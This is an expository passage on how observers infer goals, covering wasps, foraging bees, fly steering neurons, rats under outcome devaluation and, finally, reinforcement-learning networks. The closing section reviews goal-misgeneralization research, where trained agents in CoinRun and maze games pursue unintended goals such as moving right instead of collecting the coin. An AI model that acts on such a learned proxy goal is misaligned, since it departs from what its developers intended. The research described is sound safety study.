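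Teschner also watched a wasp working on a steep slope, where her caterpillar slid away six times as she turned round at the entrance. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle, pulled it above the hole and held it back with her legs while she turned. This was only one wasp, but the usual sequence gave no reason to expect this behaviour.

Keijzer offers two reasons why people still tell the story despite the evidence against it. People who think minds are special can use it to show how different insects are, and people who think minds are machines can use it to show that apparent intelligence can be mechanical. The story may also last because of how people perceive agents. In one psychological study, moving shapes that usually looked alive stopped looking alive when viewers could start the display themselves. Someone who makes a wasp repeat herself on demand may likewise stop seeing an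 agent, even though an experimenter's control over the behaviour is poor evidence about the wasp's goals. A person who kept putting back a book that somebody else kept moving would look just as mechanical for the first few rounds.

### What a foraging bee maximises

Honeybees carry nectar home in a pouch called the crop. They often leave a source with the crop partly empty, although there is more nectar to be had. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, used these part loads to compare two utility functions:

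net rate = (energy gained − energy spent) / time,

efficiency = energy gained / energy spent.

Both could be described as "make the most of the nectar". They lead to different results because a loaded bee uses more energy to fly, so carrying the last drops takes more energy than carrying the first. The following example uses invented figures.

| Load | Energy gained | Energy spent | Time | Net rate | Efficiency |
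|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a crop | 100 J | 5 J | 200 s | 0.475 J/s | 20 |
| Full crop | 200 J | 12.5 J | 360 s | 0.52 J/s | 16 |

A bee that maximised net rate would fill its crop, while one that maximised efficiency would leave with half. When Schmid-Hempel and colleagues did the calculation for real bees, the loads fitted efficiency but not net rate. *Central-place foraging in honey bees* (Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel, 1986) describes the gap between the bees' behaviour and the net-rate predictions as significant, and extends the analysis to different travel times.

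Why a bee should care about efficiency is less obvious, but one answer is that flying wears bees out. If the bee in the example can spend only 1,000 joules on flying before it dies, it can make 200 trips with half loads and bring home 20,000 joules, but only 80 trips with full loads, for 16,000. If it has plenty of energy but only ten hours, full loads give the higher net gain, 18,750 joules against 17,100. So the same aim, to bring home as much as possible, leads to different utility functions depending on whether energy or time runs out first. If this is right, bees that are short of time should carry fuller loads, which can be tested.

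The explanation also assumes that carrying nectar takes a lot of energy. *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* compared bees carrying the same crop load and found that they used more energy when the food arrived faster. It concludes that energy use depends on the reward rather than the load, and that the efficiency hypothesis "loses support". If the bee in the example used no more energy per second with a full load than with half a load, a full load would take 9 joules, its efficiency would rise to 22, and both functions would favour filling the crop. Other studies have found that load does affect energy use. Higginson and Gilbert (2004) report that later researchers have usually assumed that bees maximise efficiency, although they typically regard net rate as important too. A bee that returns early can also recruit others to the food sooner, in which case the function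 would have to count what the whole colony gains.

Both functions give each flower a fixed value for a given trip, so a bee that followed either should choose consistently. But Sharoni Shafir reported in 1994 that some honeybees' preferences were not transitive when he offered them pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in the amount of nectar. In 2002 Shafir, Thomas Waite and Brian Smith reported that adding a third type of flower could change how bees chose between the first two.

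Worms show both kinds of inconsistency when choosing between smells, and the cause is in particular neurons. Shafir suggested that bees compare flowers with one another instead of giving each its own value. For example, a bee that ignores differences in depth of less than 3 millimetres might choose among three flowers, with 1, 2 and 3 drops of nectar at depths of 2, 4 and 6 millimetres. It prefers 2 drops to 1 and 3 drops to 2, because the depths in each pair seem the same. But the flowers with 1 and 3 drops differ in depth by 4 millimetres, so if the bee cares more about a shallow flower than about extra nectar, it will take the single drop.

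No fixed value for each flower can produce that cycle, although efficiency could still be the best short description of how much nectar a bee takes home.

### A goal signal in the brain of a fly

Researchers have mostly had to infer the goals of ants, bees and wasps from behaviour, but in the fruit fly *Drosophila* they can watch a goal signal in the brain and change it.

In the experiments, a fly walks on a floating ball in front of a screen, where a bright bar moves as the fly turns, just as the sun would appear to. The fly often picks an arbitrary direction relative to the bar and keeps to it for hundreds of body lengths, and the experiments rely on this habit. Biologists already knew that a patch of activity in a group of compass neurons, called EPG cells, shifts as the fly turns, so its position shows which way the fly is facing. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting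 an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, found a similar patch in another group, the FC2 cells, and suspected that it showed which way the fly was trying to go.

The two directions are the same while a fly is on course, so to separate them the researchers suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees and held it there for two seconds. The patch in the compass neurons moved by about 90 degrees, while the patch in the FC2 cells stayed where it was, on average. Afterwards the fly turned back to its old course. The analysis included only trials in which the fly turned back, because a fly that didn't might have changed its goal.

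A set of 24 neurons called PFL3 cells receives both signals. *Drosophila*'s wiring had already led researchers to suspect that these cells steer, as *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex* explains. Half of them promote left turns and half promote right turns. Mussells Pires and colleagues model the activity of each cell as

f(cos(H − H₀) + d × cos(G − G₀)),

where H is the fly's heading, G is its goal direction, H₀ and G₀ are the heading and goal that the cell responds to most, d is the relative strength of the goal signal, and f is a curve that makes strong inputs count for more. A left-turn cell and a right-turn cell that share a goal input prefer different headings. As a result, the left-turn cells as a group are most active when the fly faces about 70 degrees to the right of its goal, and the right-turn cells when it faces about 70 degrees to the left.

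With d = 1 and squaring in place of f, the average activity comes to 1 + cos(e − 70°) for the left-turn cells and 1 + cos(e + 70°) for the right-turn cells, where e is how far to the right of its goal the fly is facing. (Squaring is too crude for a single cell, but the totals have roughly the right shape.)

| Fly faces | Left-turn cells | Right-turn cells | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 1.34 | 1.34 | None |
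| 30° to the right of it | 1.77 | 0.83 | Left |
| 90° to the right of it | 1.94 | 0.06 | Left, faster |
| Directly away from it | 0.66 | 0.66 | None |

The last row implies that a fly facing exactly the wrong way would get no signal to turn, but real flies turn quickly in that position. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, found that a third group, the PFL2 cells, is most active when a fly faces this way. When they stimulated these cells, flies slowed down and turned, often in an unpredictable direction. Either direction works, because the PFL3 cells can take over once the fly has started to turn.

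A device description would explain the behavior so far nearly as well. A fly that keeps the bar 60 degrees to its left could be following the rule "turn until the bar is 60 degrees to the left", which also predicts that it will turn back when the bar jumps. Mussells Pires and colleagues therefore changed the goal signal. They made the FC2 cells sensitive to light and used a laser to activate them at one of two sites, which should represent nearly opposite directions. The flies tended to take one heading when the first site was activated and another when the second was, and the two headings differed by 166 degrees on average. Flies without the light-sensitive protein did not switch headings in this way.

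The rule about the bar doesn't predict this, since only the activity in the fly's brain had changed. An observer could write a new rule for each site, but "turn until the heading matches the goal signal" covers both sites and all the earlier trials. The evidence for this rule is also stronger than behaviour alone could provide, because experimenters can separately test its two claims, that a certain signal stands for the goal and that another circuit acts on it. When they silenced about 10 of the 24 PFL3 cells, flies could hold slightly fewer directions than normal, and the reduction was about as large as the model predicted.

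In that last test, flies walked into the wind while it was blowing, even when the researchers had silenced their compass neurons. The rule "turn into the wind" is enough to explain this behavior. After the wind stopped, normal flies kept to the direction it had come from for several minutes, and returned to it when the bar jumped to the opposite side. Flies with silenced compass neurons could not do this. Walking in the same direction therefore required a stored goal only after the wind stopped, and an observer could not have detected that change from the fly's path.

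A thermostat also has a target that someone can read and change on its dial. Westeinde and colleagues compare the fly's circuit to a servomechanism, an engineer's device for keeping something pointed at a target. Finding a goal signal shows that the target is part of the system, and not just an observer's convenient description, but it doesn't show that the system is more than a sophisticated thermostat. Unlike a thermostat, the fly also sets its own target, from the wind it has felt or for no obvious reason. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, FC2 cells signal the direction of the edge of a plume of odour before the fly turns back towards it, so someone observing the brain can predict the turn.

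Even this evidence leaves some doubts about goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair still fits, because someone could describe the same circuit as making the fly avoid the direction opposite to the one the signal marks. The fly may also store its goal somewhere other than in FC2 activity. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw the patch drift while the fly's longer-term course stayed the same, and they suggest that the memory may lie in the connections to these cells.

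The signal also gives only a direction, whereas a utility function would have to include how much that direction is worth to the fly compared with others. The closest thing to this in the experiments is how hard the fly tries. In one set of recordings by Westeinde and colleagues, flies corrected only 248 of 1,325 jumps of the scene. The electrical response of the PFL2 and PFL3 cells was larger when a fly holding a steady course corrected a jump than when a wandering fly left one uncorrected, which suggests that the brain can adjust how strongly the fly steers. Westeinde and colleagues think the brain might strengthen steering for a valuable goal, but their flies weren't walking towards anything in particular, so the experiment could not test that.

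## Rats and the devalued reward

The fly experiments could not test how much the animal values a goal, but psychologists can change how much a rat values a reward and see whether its behaviour changes. A hungry rat in a box with a lever and a food tray soon learns to press the lever for pellets, apparently because it wants the food.

Blaisdell's *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (2017) starts from Edward Thorndike's law of effect, an older explanation that doesn't require the rat to want anything. Under this law, a satisfying result strengthens the connection between a situation and what the animal has just done there. The pellets would then explain how the rat came to press the lever, but once the connection was strong, the lever would trigger a press even if the rat expected nothing. "When the lever is there, press it" is a device description, and as long as the pellets stay good,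 it predicts the same behaviour as "the rat wants the pellets".

### Making the food worthless

Outcome devaluation distinguishes between these descriptions by making the reward worthless after training. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports the first experiments of this kind. Hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and got another kind for free. The experimenters then made one group ill after eating the earned food and a control group ill after eating the free food, so that each group came to dislike that food. When the rats were put back with the lever, which no longer delivered anything, those that disliked the earned food pressed less than the control group.

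Each step rules out an alternative explanation. If the rats had become ill at the lever, illness might have weakened the connection between lever and pressing, just as food had strengthened it. The same could have happened if pressing had produced the disgusting food during the test. The control group had also been ill and learned an aversion, so general sickness or fear can't explain the difference. In the second experiment, the earned and free foods alternated strictly within every session, so the rats were equally used to both. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

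The law of effect can't easily explain the result, because nothing bad had ever followed a press. To predict it, an observer has to know that pressing produced this food and that the rat no longer wanted it. The observer could add "unless the pellets have made you ill" to the device description, but that exception refers to what the lever produces, and the observer would have to repeat it for everything else the rat does to get pellets.

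The reward can be devalued with fullness instead of illness, as in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. Before one test, the mice had 45 minutes to drink the flavour they had worked for, and before another they drank a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for.

### From action to habit

*Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes a 1982 experiment in which Adams varied how much training rats received before the food was devalued. One group made 100 rewarded presses and another made 500. After the devaluation, the rats that had made 100 presses pressed less, while those that had made 500 pressed as much as if the food were still good.

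At 50 rewarded presses a day, a rat would reach 100 presses after two days and 500 after ten. It might press for the pellets in the first week and out of habit in the second, with no visible change in the movement. Adams compared different rats, so this assumes that a single rat would change in the same way. The rat's brain is equally complex in both weeks, so an observer can't tell from complexity alone whether a goal explains the pressing.

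One of a rat's actions can depend on the food's current value while another does not, even on the same day. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, devaluation reduced rats' visits to the food tray but not how often they pressed the lever. The rats had evidently learned to dislike the food. It was useful to describe their tray visits, but not their lever pressing, in terms of wanting the food.

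Long training doesn't always produce a habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions, and they still pressed less after drinking alcohol than after drinking sucrose. One likely reason is that they were on a ratio schedule, in which a certain fraction of presses produces a reward, rather than an interval schedule, in which the first press after a certain time does.

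| Presses per minute | Ratio schedule, 1 press in 10 | Interval schedule, 10 seconds on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 rewards | Just under 6 rewards |
| 60 | 6 rewards | Just under 6 rewards |

Pressing twice as fast doubles the rewards on the ratio schedule but makes almost no difference on the interval schedule. Animals trained on interval schedules are less sensitive to devaluation, perhaps because they have less evidence that their pressing affects the rewards they get.

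Having a choice during training also helps to keep an action goal-directed. Klossek and colleagues gave 42 children aged three and four a touch screen with two butterflies, each of which played clips from a different cartoon. Half the children always saw both butterflies and could choose, while the rest saw one at a time. After about ten clips of each cartoon, the experimenters showed three clips from one cartoon five times each to make the children tired of it. Then they let every child touch either butterfly for a minute, with neither butterfly playing clips any more. Children who had been able to choose during training favoured the butterfly for the other cartoon, while the rest showed no such preference.

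Training took only about six minutes, so the insensitive children hardly had time to form a habit through repetition. They may have lost track of what their touches did, or never learned it well, since someone who responds steadily to the only option rarely finds out what happens when they don't respond.

### When the action stops mattering

A rat that presses because pressing produces pellets should also notice if pressing stops making a difference. We can measure the link between action and outcome as

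probability of a pellet after a press − probability of a pellet without a press.

Suppose a pellet arrives in 10% of the seconds when the rat presses and in none of the others, so the link between pressing and food is 0.1. The experimenter then adds free pellets in 10% of the other seconds. Food follows pressing as often as before, so the law of effect doesn't obviously predict that the rat will stop, but the link is now 0 and the rat would get just as much food without pressing. Blaisdell lists changing this link and devaluing the outcome as ways to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits.

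Moderately trained rats generally press less when given free pellets, but the extra food also makes them less hungry. A better design uses two actions that earn different foods and gives away only one of the foods. General hunger affects both actions, but the free food makes only one of them pointless.

Experimenters can go further and make the action cancel the reward. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, show the record of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food. It pecked at the signal, although it had never needed to peck to get the food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so the food came back, and the pigeon started pecking again. This happened twice in 40 trials.

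The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal might keep approaching food in such an experiment because it still got the food some of the time, which could sustain a belief that approaching worked. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this doesn't fit the cycles. The pigeon got food on the trials when it didn't peck, and this food started it pecking again. The signal seems to have attracted pecks whenever it predicted food, whatever effect the pecks had.

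The pigeon may well still have wanted the food. If the experimenters had made it ill after it ate the grain, it might have pecked less because the signal would have predicted something unpleasant. An animal can therefore pass the devaluation test without knowing what its action does. Visits to a food tray raise the same doubt, since food has appeared there before.

In 1990, Heyes and Dickinson proposed that an action is goal-directed if it depends on both the animal's knowledge of what the action causes and how much the animal currently wants the result. They call these a belief and a desire, and require them to combine rationally. Adams and Dickinson's rats meet both conditions. The two groups differed only in which food they had learned to dislike, and this could affect how much they pressed the lever only if they had learned which food the lever produced.

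Allen and Bekoff objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about beliefs, since a researcher can always change some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson accept this but want researchers to say when they would give up such a claim. Otherwise, they argue, one could just as well attribute beliefs to sunflowers that turn towards the light. The usefulness of a behaviour doesn't show that an animal has beliefs, because evolution can make a reflex look sensible in the animal's natural surroundings. *E. coli* is attracted even to some chemicals it cannot metabolise, which shows why experimenters have to break the usual link between cue and benefit.

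### The rat has to taste it

A rat may fail the devaluation test because it doesn't yet know that the food has become bad. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) summarises earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose solution in a single session and then had an injection that made them ill. The next time, they pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again in the meantime and found it disgusting. If the illness had simply taught them that sucrose makes them sick, they should have pressed less even without tasting it again.

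This explanation makes a prediction that the experimenters could test by giving some rats a taste of sucrose and others none, although it can sound like an excuse made up to save the goal description, like saying that a candle has fooled a thermostat. The rat's pressing is apparently guided by a value stored from experience, which is a proxy for how good the food would be now and can be out of date.

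The psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats could respond to devaluation without tasting the food again. In his experiments, hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After one of the foods was followed by a single illness, the rats performed the action that had produced that food less often. Balleine and colleagues noticed that their own earlier rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the reward, while Rescorla's had no panel. They suspected that the last action before the reward changes at once, while earlier actions change only after the rat tastes the food again.

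To test this, they taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and half did the reverse. Eight rats had the injection immediately after one session with sucrose as the reward, and the other eight had it six hours later, too late to connect it with the sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats that had been ill straight after the session performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again after the illness reduced the first action but made no difference to the second.

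One stored value for sucrose cannot explain both results. The first action is useful only as a step towards the second, so a rat that no longer liked sucrose should do less of both. Balleine and colleagues think that actions close to the reward depend partly on what the rat expects from the surrounding cues, and that earlier actions depend on the value the rat has learned by tasting. This explanation fits both experiments, but an observer then needs to know where an action comes in the sequence as well as how much the rat likes sucrose.

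### Trying to create habits in people

People should form habits too, but it has been hard to show this by training them for longer. In a 2009 study of only 31 people, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that those who had practised pressing keys for snacks on three days were less sensitive to devaluation than those who had practised on one. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce such an effect, the last two of which closely copied Tricomi's experiment.

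| Purpose of the action | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials |
| Avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials |
| Earn points | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials |
| Earn snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
| Earn snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

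None of these experiments showed that longer training reliably made people less sensitive to devaluation. In the first, the experimenters disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the participants. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist. De Wit and colleagues suggest that people may form habits but override them, or that the training was still too short. They also wondered whether the noise and stress of Tricomi's brain scanner had helped produce habits. Another group later repeated the experiment in a scanner and found no effect of training.

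In two of the later replications, many people kept pressing for the devalued snack after only one day's practice. The researchers concluded that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it lose money. Of 107 students, 71 clearly changed their behaviour and 36 changed it less. The 36 also rated the devalued outcome higher. When the team reanalysed the earlier studies, they again found that people pressed more for the devalued snack if their liking for it had fallen less.

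This doesn't account for everyone, since the correlation between how well the devaluation had worked and how much the students changed their behaviour was only 0.32. But it shows that unchanged behaviour can mean either that the action is a habit or that the experimenter failed to make the outcome worthless. Researchers therefore need to check separately whether each person or animal still likes the outcome. With rats, they can see whether the animal still eats the food.

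Newer methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* had people play a game on their phones, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. The people who engaged most with the game were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had more practice and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude between 30% and 50% of participants. These results suggest that people form habits, but not that a fixed number of repetitions will produce one.

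### Thirsty crickets

Insects can pass part of the test. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (Mizunami, 2021) reviews experiments in which thirsty crickets learned to associate an odour with water. After four pairings on one day, they preferred this odour to another, but not if they had drunk their fill beforehand. After four pairings a day for three days, they preferred it even after drinking their fill.

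Neither twelve pairings in one day nor six a day for two days had the same effect, so the intervals between sessions must matter as well as the number of pairings. A drug that blocks octopamine, a chemical that insect neurons use to signal reward, removed the preference after one day's training but not after three. The crickets' response seems to depend on a signal of water's value at first, but not after more training. Honeybees and fruit flies also respond less to an odour after researchers devalue the reward it predicts.

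These crickets changed from sensitive to insensitive to devaluation much as Adams's rats did, though their brains are far smaller. But the experiments tested only half of Heyes and Dickinson's criterion. During training, water followed the odour whatever the cricket did, so the cricket could learn what the odour predicted but not what its actions caused. An experiment in which crickets had to do one thing for water and another for food could test both halves.

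### Why an animal might store values

If a simple rule often works, it is not obvious why an animal should store how much things are worth. One answer is that rules multiply faster than options. An animal that chooses between options in pairs, with a separate rule for each pair, needs

n(n − 1)/2

rules for n options. Alternatively, it could store one value for each option and take the higher.

| Options | Rules for pairs | Stored values |
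|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |

Values are also easier to update. If one of ten foods becomes poisonous, an animal with values has to change one number, while an animal with rules may have to change nine of its 45 rules. Rules have the advantage that they can represent a cycle of preferences, like the worms' preferences among smells.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that preferences become useful as an animal's options multiply. He contrasts them with drives, where only the strongest controls behaviour. Suppose a hungry, slightly thirsty animal can go to a patch with food worth 6 or to one with food worth 5 and water worth 2. An animal driven by hunger alone will go to the first patch, but one that adds up the values will go to the second.

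Sterelny still thinks drives can achieve a great deal, and he doubts that many animals have much more than drives. An animal's surroundings may contain camouflaged prey and deceptive rivals, but the parts of its body don't benefit from misleading one another about what it needs. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, gives preferences a larger role, arguing that an animal in complex surroundings can benefit from storing the expected values of situations and actions. Even a perfect hunger signal doesn't indicate how much a particular fruit is worth. This seems right, and the rats that had to taste the sucrose again are a good example, because their thirst could not indicate that sucrose had become disgusting.

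Some researchers go further and claim that options can compete only if the brain puts them on a common scale. Spurrett (2009) examines this claim in *Need there be a common currency for decision-making?* Some neuroeconomists, who study the brain's role in economic choices, look for this scale in the firing rates of particular neurons. But a common scale can mean either a pattern in an animal's choices or something in the process that produces them, as Spurrett points out in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*. An animal that followed 45 separate rules and stored no values could still happen to choose consistently, and its choices would then show the pattern.

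Outcome devaluation can provide evidence about the process that produces a rat's behavior. If one stored value for pellets guides everything a rat does to get them, reducing that value should affect all of those actions. Sometimes it does. Rats that had tasted the sucrose again after it was devalued went to the tray less and pressed the lever less. But other rats avoided the tray and kept pressing the lever, so a rat has at most a common scale that doesn't guide some of its actions.

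### Three kinds of rationality

In *The tribulations of Rationality in Philosophy, Economics and Biology*, Kacelnik (2004) distinguishes three meanings of "rational". Philosophers and psychologists ask whether someone has appropriate reasons for what they believe or do. Economists ask whether choices are consistent with one another. Biologists ask whether behaviour serves an animal's survival and reproduction.

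Devaluing the outcome and changing its link to the action are tests of psychological rationality, because they show whether an action depends on what the animal knows and wants. They can't show that a rat reflects on its reasons, and a rat could pass both while choosing inconsistently among ten foods. GARP and the search for cycles test economic rationality. To test biological rationality, researchers have to compare what an animal does with what would maximize its offspring, or a stand-in such as the energy a bee brings home.

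An animal can be rational in one of these ways and not in another. For example, one that always chose the smallest meal would be consistent but would starve. In *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, Gigerenzer discusses the opposite case, described by Kacelnik and two colleagues, in which animals look inconsistent because they sometimes try poorer food sources in case these have improved.

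The rat that keeps pressing for food it now dislikes fails the psychological test, but its habit may still be biologically rational. Food that was good for the last 500 presses will usually be good for the next one, and a rat that doesn't have to consider each press can attend to something else. The habit does harm only when the food changes and the rat keeps pressing anyway, which may be rare outside a laboratory.

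## Networks trained to play games and solve mazes

A rat's habit can outlast the value of the food that produced it. The behaviour of an artificial neural network trained by reinforcement learning can diverge even more easily from the reward used to train it. Such a network might take in a picture of a game and return a probability for each possible move. Millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine which pictures lead to which moves. At first the network plays roughly at random. After each batch of play, a training program adjusts the weights so that moves followed by more reward than expected become more probable. The reward therefore goes to the training program, not to the network. When training ends, the programmers freeze the weights, and the network keeps playing without any reward. Training favours policies that earned reward in the situations that came up, but policies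 that earned the same amount there may behave very differently in other situations.

### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a simple video game. The character starts at the left of a level, has to get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns 10 points by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the networks usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

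Moving the coin separates things that had always gone together, as carrying a desert ant to the wrong place does. During training, utility functions for getting the coin, reaching the wall and moving right all predicted the same run. The character's behavior after the coin was moved counted against getting the coin as the goal. To distinguish reaching the wall from moving right, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

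| Suggested goal | Training levels | Coin moved | Wall made permeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Fits | Fails | |
| Reach the wall | Fits | Fits | Fails |
| Keep moving right | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The experiment is still a standard example of an AI system acquiring an unintended goal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the network went to the coin's original location. It did end up there in ordinary levels, but its behavior when the wall was permeable suggests that its goal did not involve a particular location.

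The coin may still have had a weak influence on the network's behavior. A network that ignores the coin will often hit it by accident, but Langosco and colleagues' network missed it less often than it would have missed an invisible one. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the network got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. This may be only because the trained network was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

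"Keep moving right and avoid obstacles" is also close to a device description. The network had no memory, so each move depended only on the current picture. A goal is more useful for describing the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained on mazes with cheese in the top right corner. These networks went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The route there may lead down or left in places. A network that only moved up and right would get stuck at those points, but the goal of reaching the corner predicts the correct turn.

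During training, the CoinRun network had a second output, the critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic looks more like a utility function than any other part of the network. It gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible, and the highest just before the wall. The character walked straight on when it reached that point, whereas someone who treated the critic's estimates as the network's goal would have predicted that it would stop there.

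### More varied training

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the network became much more likely to pursue it. Rohin Shah and others repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the network to find them anywhere.

A few training levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one don't always help, and Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If cheese is worth 1 point and lies in the corner of 99 mazes out of 100, a network that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average. Training that stops within 0.01 points of the best possible score may never correct this. In two of their three games, networks kept pursuing the wrong goal unless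 at least about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the right one.

Their remedy is to choose levels by regret, which is the best possible score minus the network's score. For the network that always goes to the corner, regret is 0 in 99 mazes and 1 in the last, so a program that looks for high regret will keep presenting mazes like the last one. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. They failed in some other cases. In a game with keys and chests, one did worse than ordinary training, probably because it estimated the best possible score badly.

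### Predicting preferences from training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict what a network would pursue based on its training. They trained 108 networks to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Some learned to find one object, and others learned to find one and then a second. Then they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the network reached first. They tested every network on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

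To summarise the choices, they gave each object a score s for each network, so that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If object A scores 1 point higher than object B, the network should choose A 73% of the time. If B also scores 1 point higher than C, the network should choose A over C 88% of the time, so a network whose preferences formed a cycle would not fit. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the favourite in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, which is similar to the result for worms choosing between smells and salts. This consistency is a little surprising, because the networks had trained with only one object in the maze.

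Shape generally influenced the networks more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a network trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So an observer can't assume that networks will always generalise from the same feature.

Partly inspired by Rescorla's theory of how animals learn associations, Brown and Young also built a model that predicts preferences from the training history. In the model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the features' values until that sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 10, every feature starts at 0, and colours and shapes are learned equally fast.

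| Feature | After training on a red cross | After further training on a black cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 5 |
| Cross | 5 | 7.5 |
| Black | 0 | 2.5 |

In the second stage, the cross already supplies 5 of the 10 points, so black and cross share only the remaining 5. The network should prefer a red ring to a black ring, even though it trained on black most recently. The real networks showed the same general pattern. Old values persisted, repeated features became stronger, and new features gained less when they appeared alongside familiar ones.

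The full model has 57 adjustable parameters for 298 networks, including some trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. After Brown and Young fitted it to networks with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of networks with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, and all the networks had the same basic design. Still, the model produces a utility function for a network before anyone has observed its choices, which Shah's construction cannot do.

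### Frozen networks and the process that trains them

A thermostat is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it would not adapt if its actions affected the world differently. The same is true of a network whose weights are frozen. Suppose the programmers of CoinRun make coins worthless and give points for staying at the left-hand end. A frozen network will keep running right however many levels it plays, so it is not an agent. If the programmers resume training under the new rules, the weights will change and the network should learn to stay on the left. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

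Outcome devaluation is a harder test than moving the coin. A network with more varied training would follow the coin to a new place because the coin is in the picture. But the picture doesn't show what the coin is worth, so the frozen network would keep collecting worthless coins, much as Adams's rats, after 500 rewarded presses, kept pressing when the reward had been devalued. Such a network will fail the test whatever it pursues, unless its input shows the reward's current value.

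An evolved reflex is related to natural selection in a similar way. An *E. coli* cell swims towards methyl-aspartate, which it can't use as food, and it won't learn to stop. If this regularly drew cells away from food, selection could favour mutants that ignored the chemical, so the population would adapt although the individual cell would not. Langosco and colleagues make a similar comparison with people, who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. But people also learn during their lives, so they are themselves agents by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

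Whether a system changes its policy depends partly on how an observer describes its memory. If a policy covers every possible history, even a rat that learns is following one fixed rule, such as "press while pressing has recently produced food". In the mouse example, Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each trial as a new decision and counting what the mouse learned in earlier trials as a change of policy. The CoinRun network could not carry anything over from one level to the next, but a frozen network with a lasting memory might pass the test.

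The result also depends on which variables the observer includes. If the model omits the real utility, the observer will identify its direct causes as the utility instead. Someone who recorded the character's position during CoinRun's training, but not the coin or the points, would conclude that the goal of training was to get the character to the right-hand end.

### Editing the signal for cheese

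Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internal workings of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks. In training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five area in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Always predicting that it would go to the cheese would have been right in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes, while a formula based on three distances was right in 82.4%.

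One of these was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the point where the two routes part, which mattered even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. This would be odd for a system that only weighed the cheese against the effort of reaching it, since that effort depends on the route around the walls. It makes more sense if seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit.

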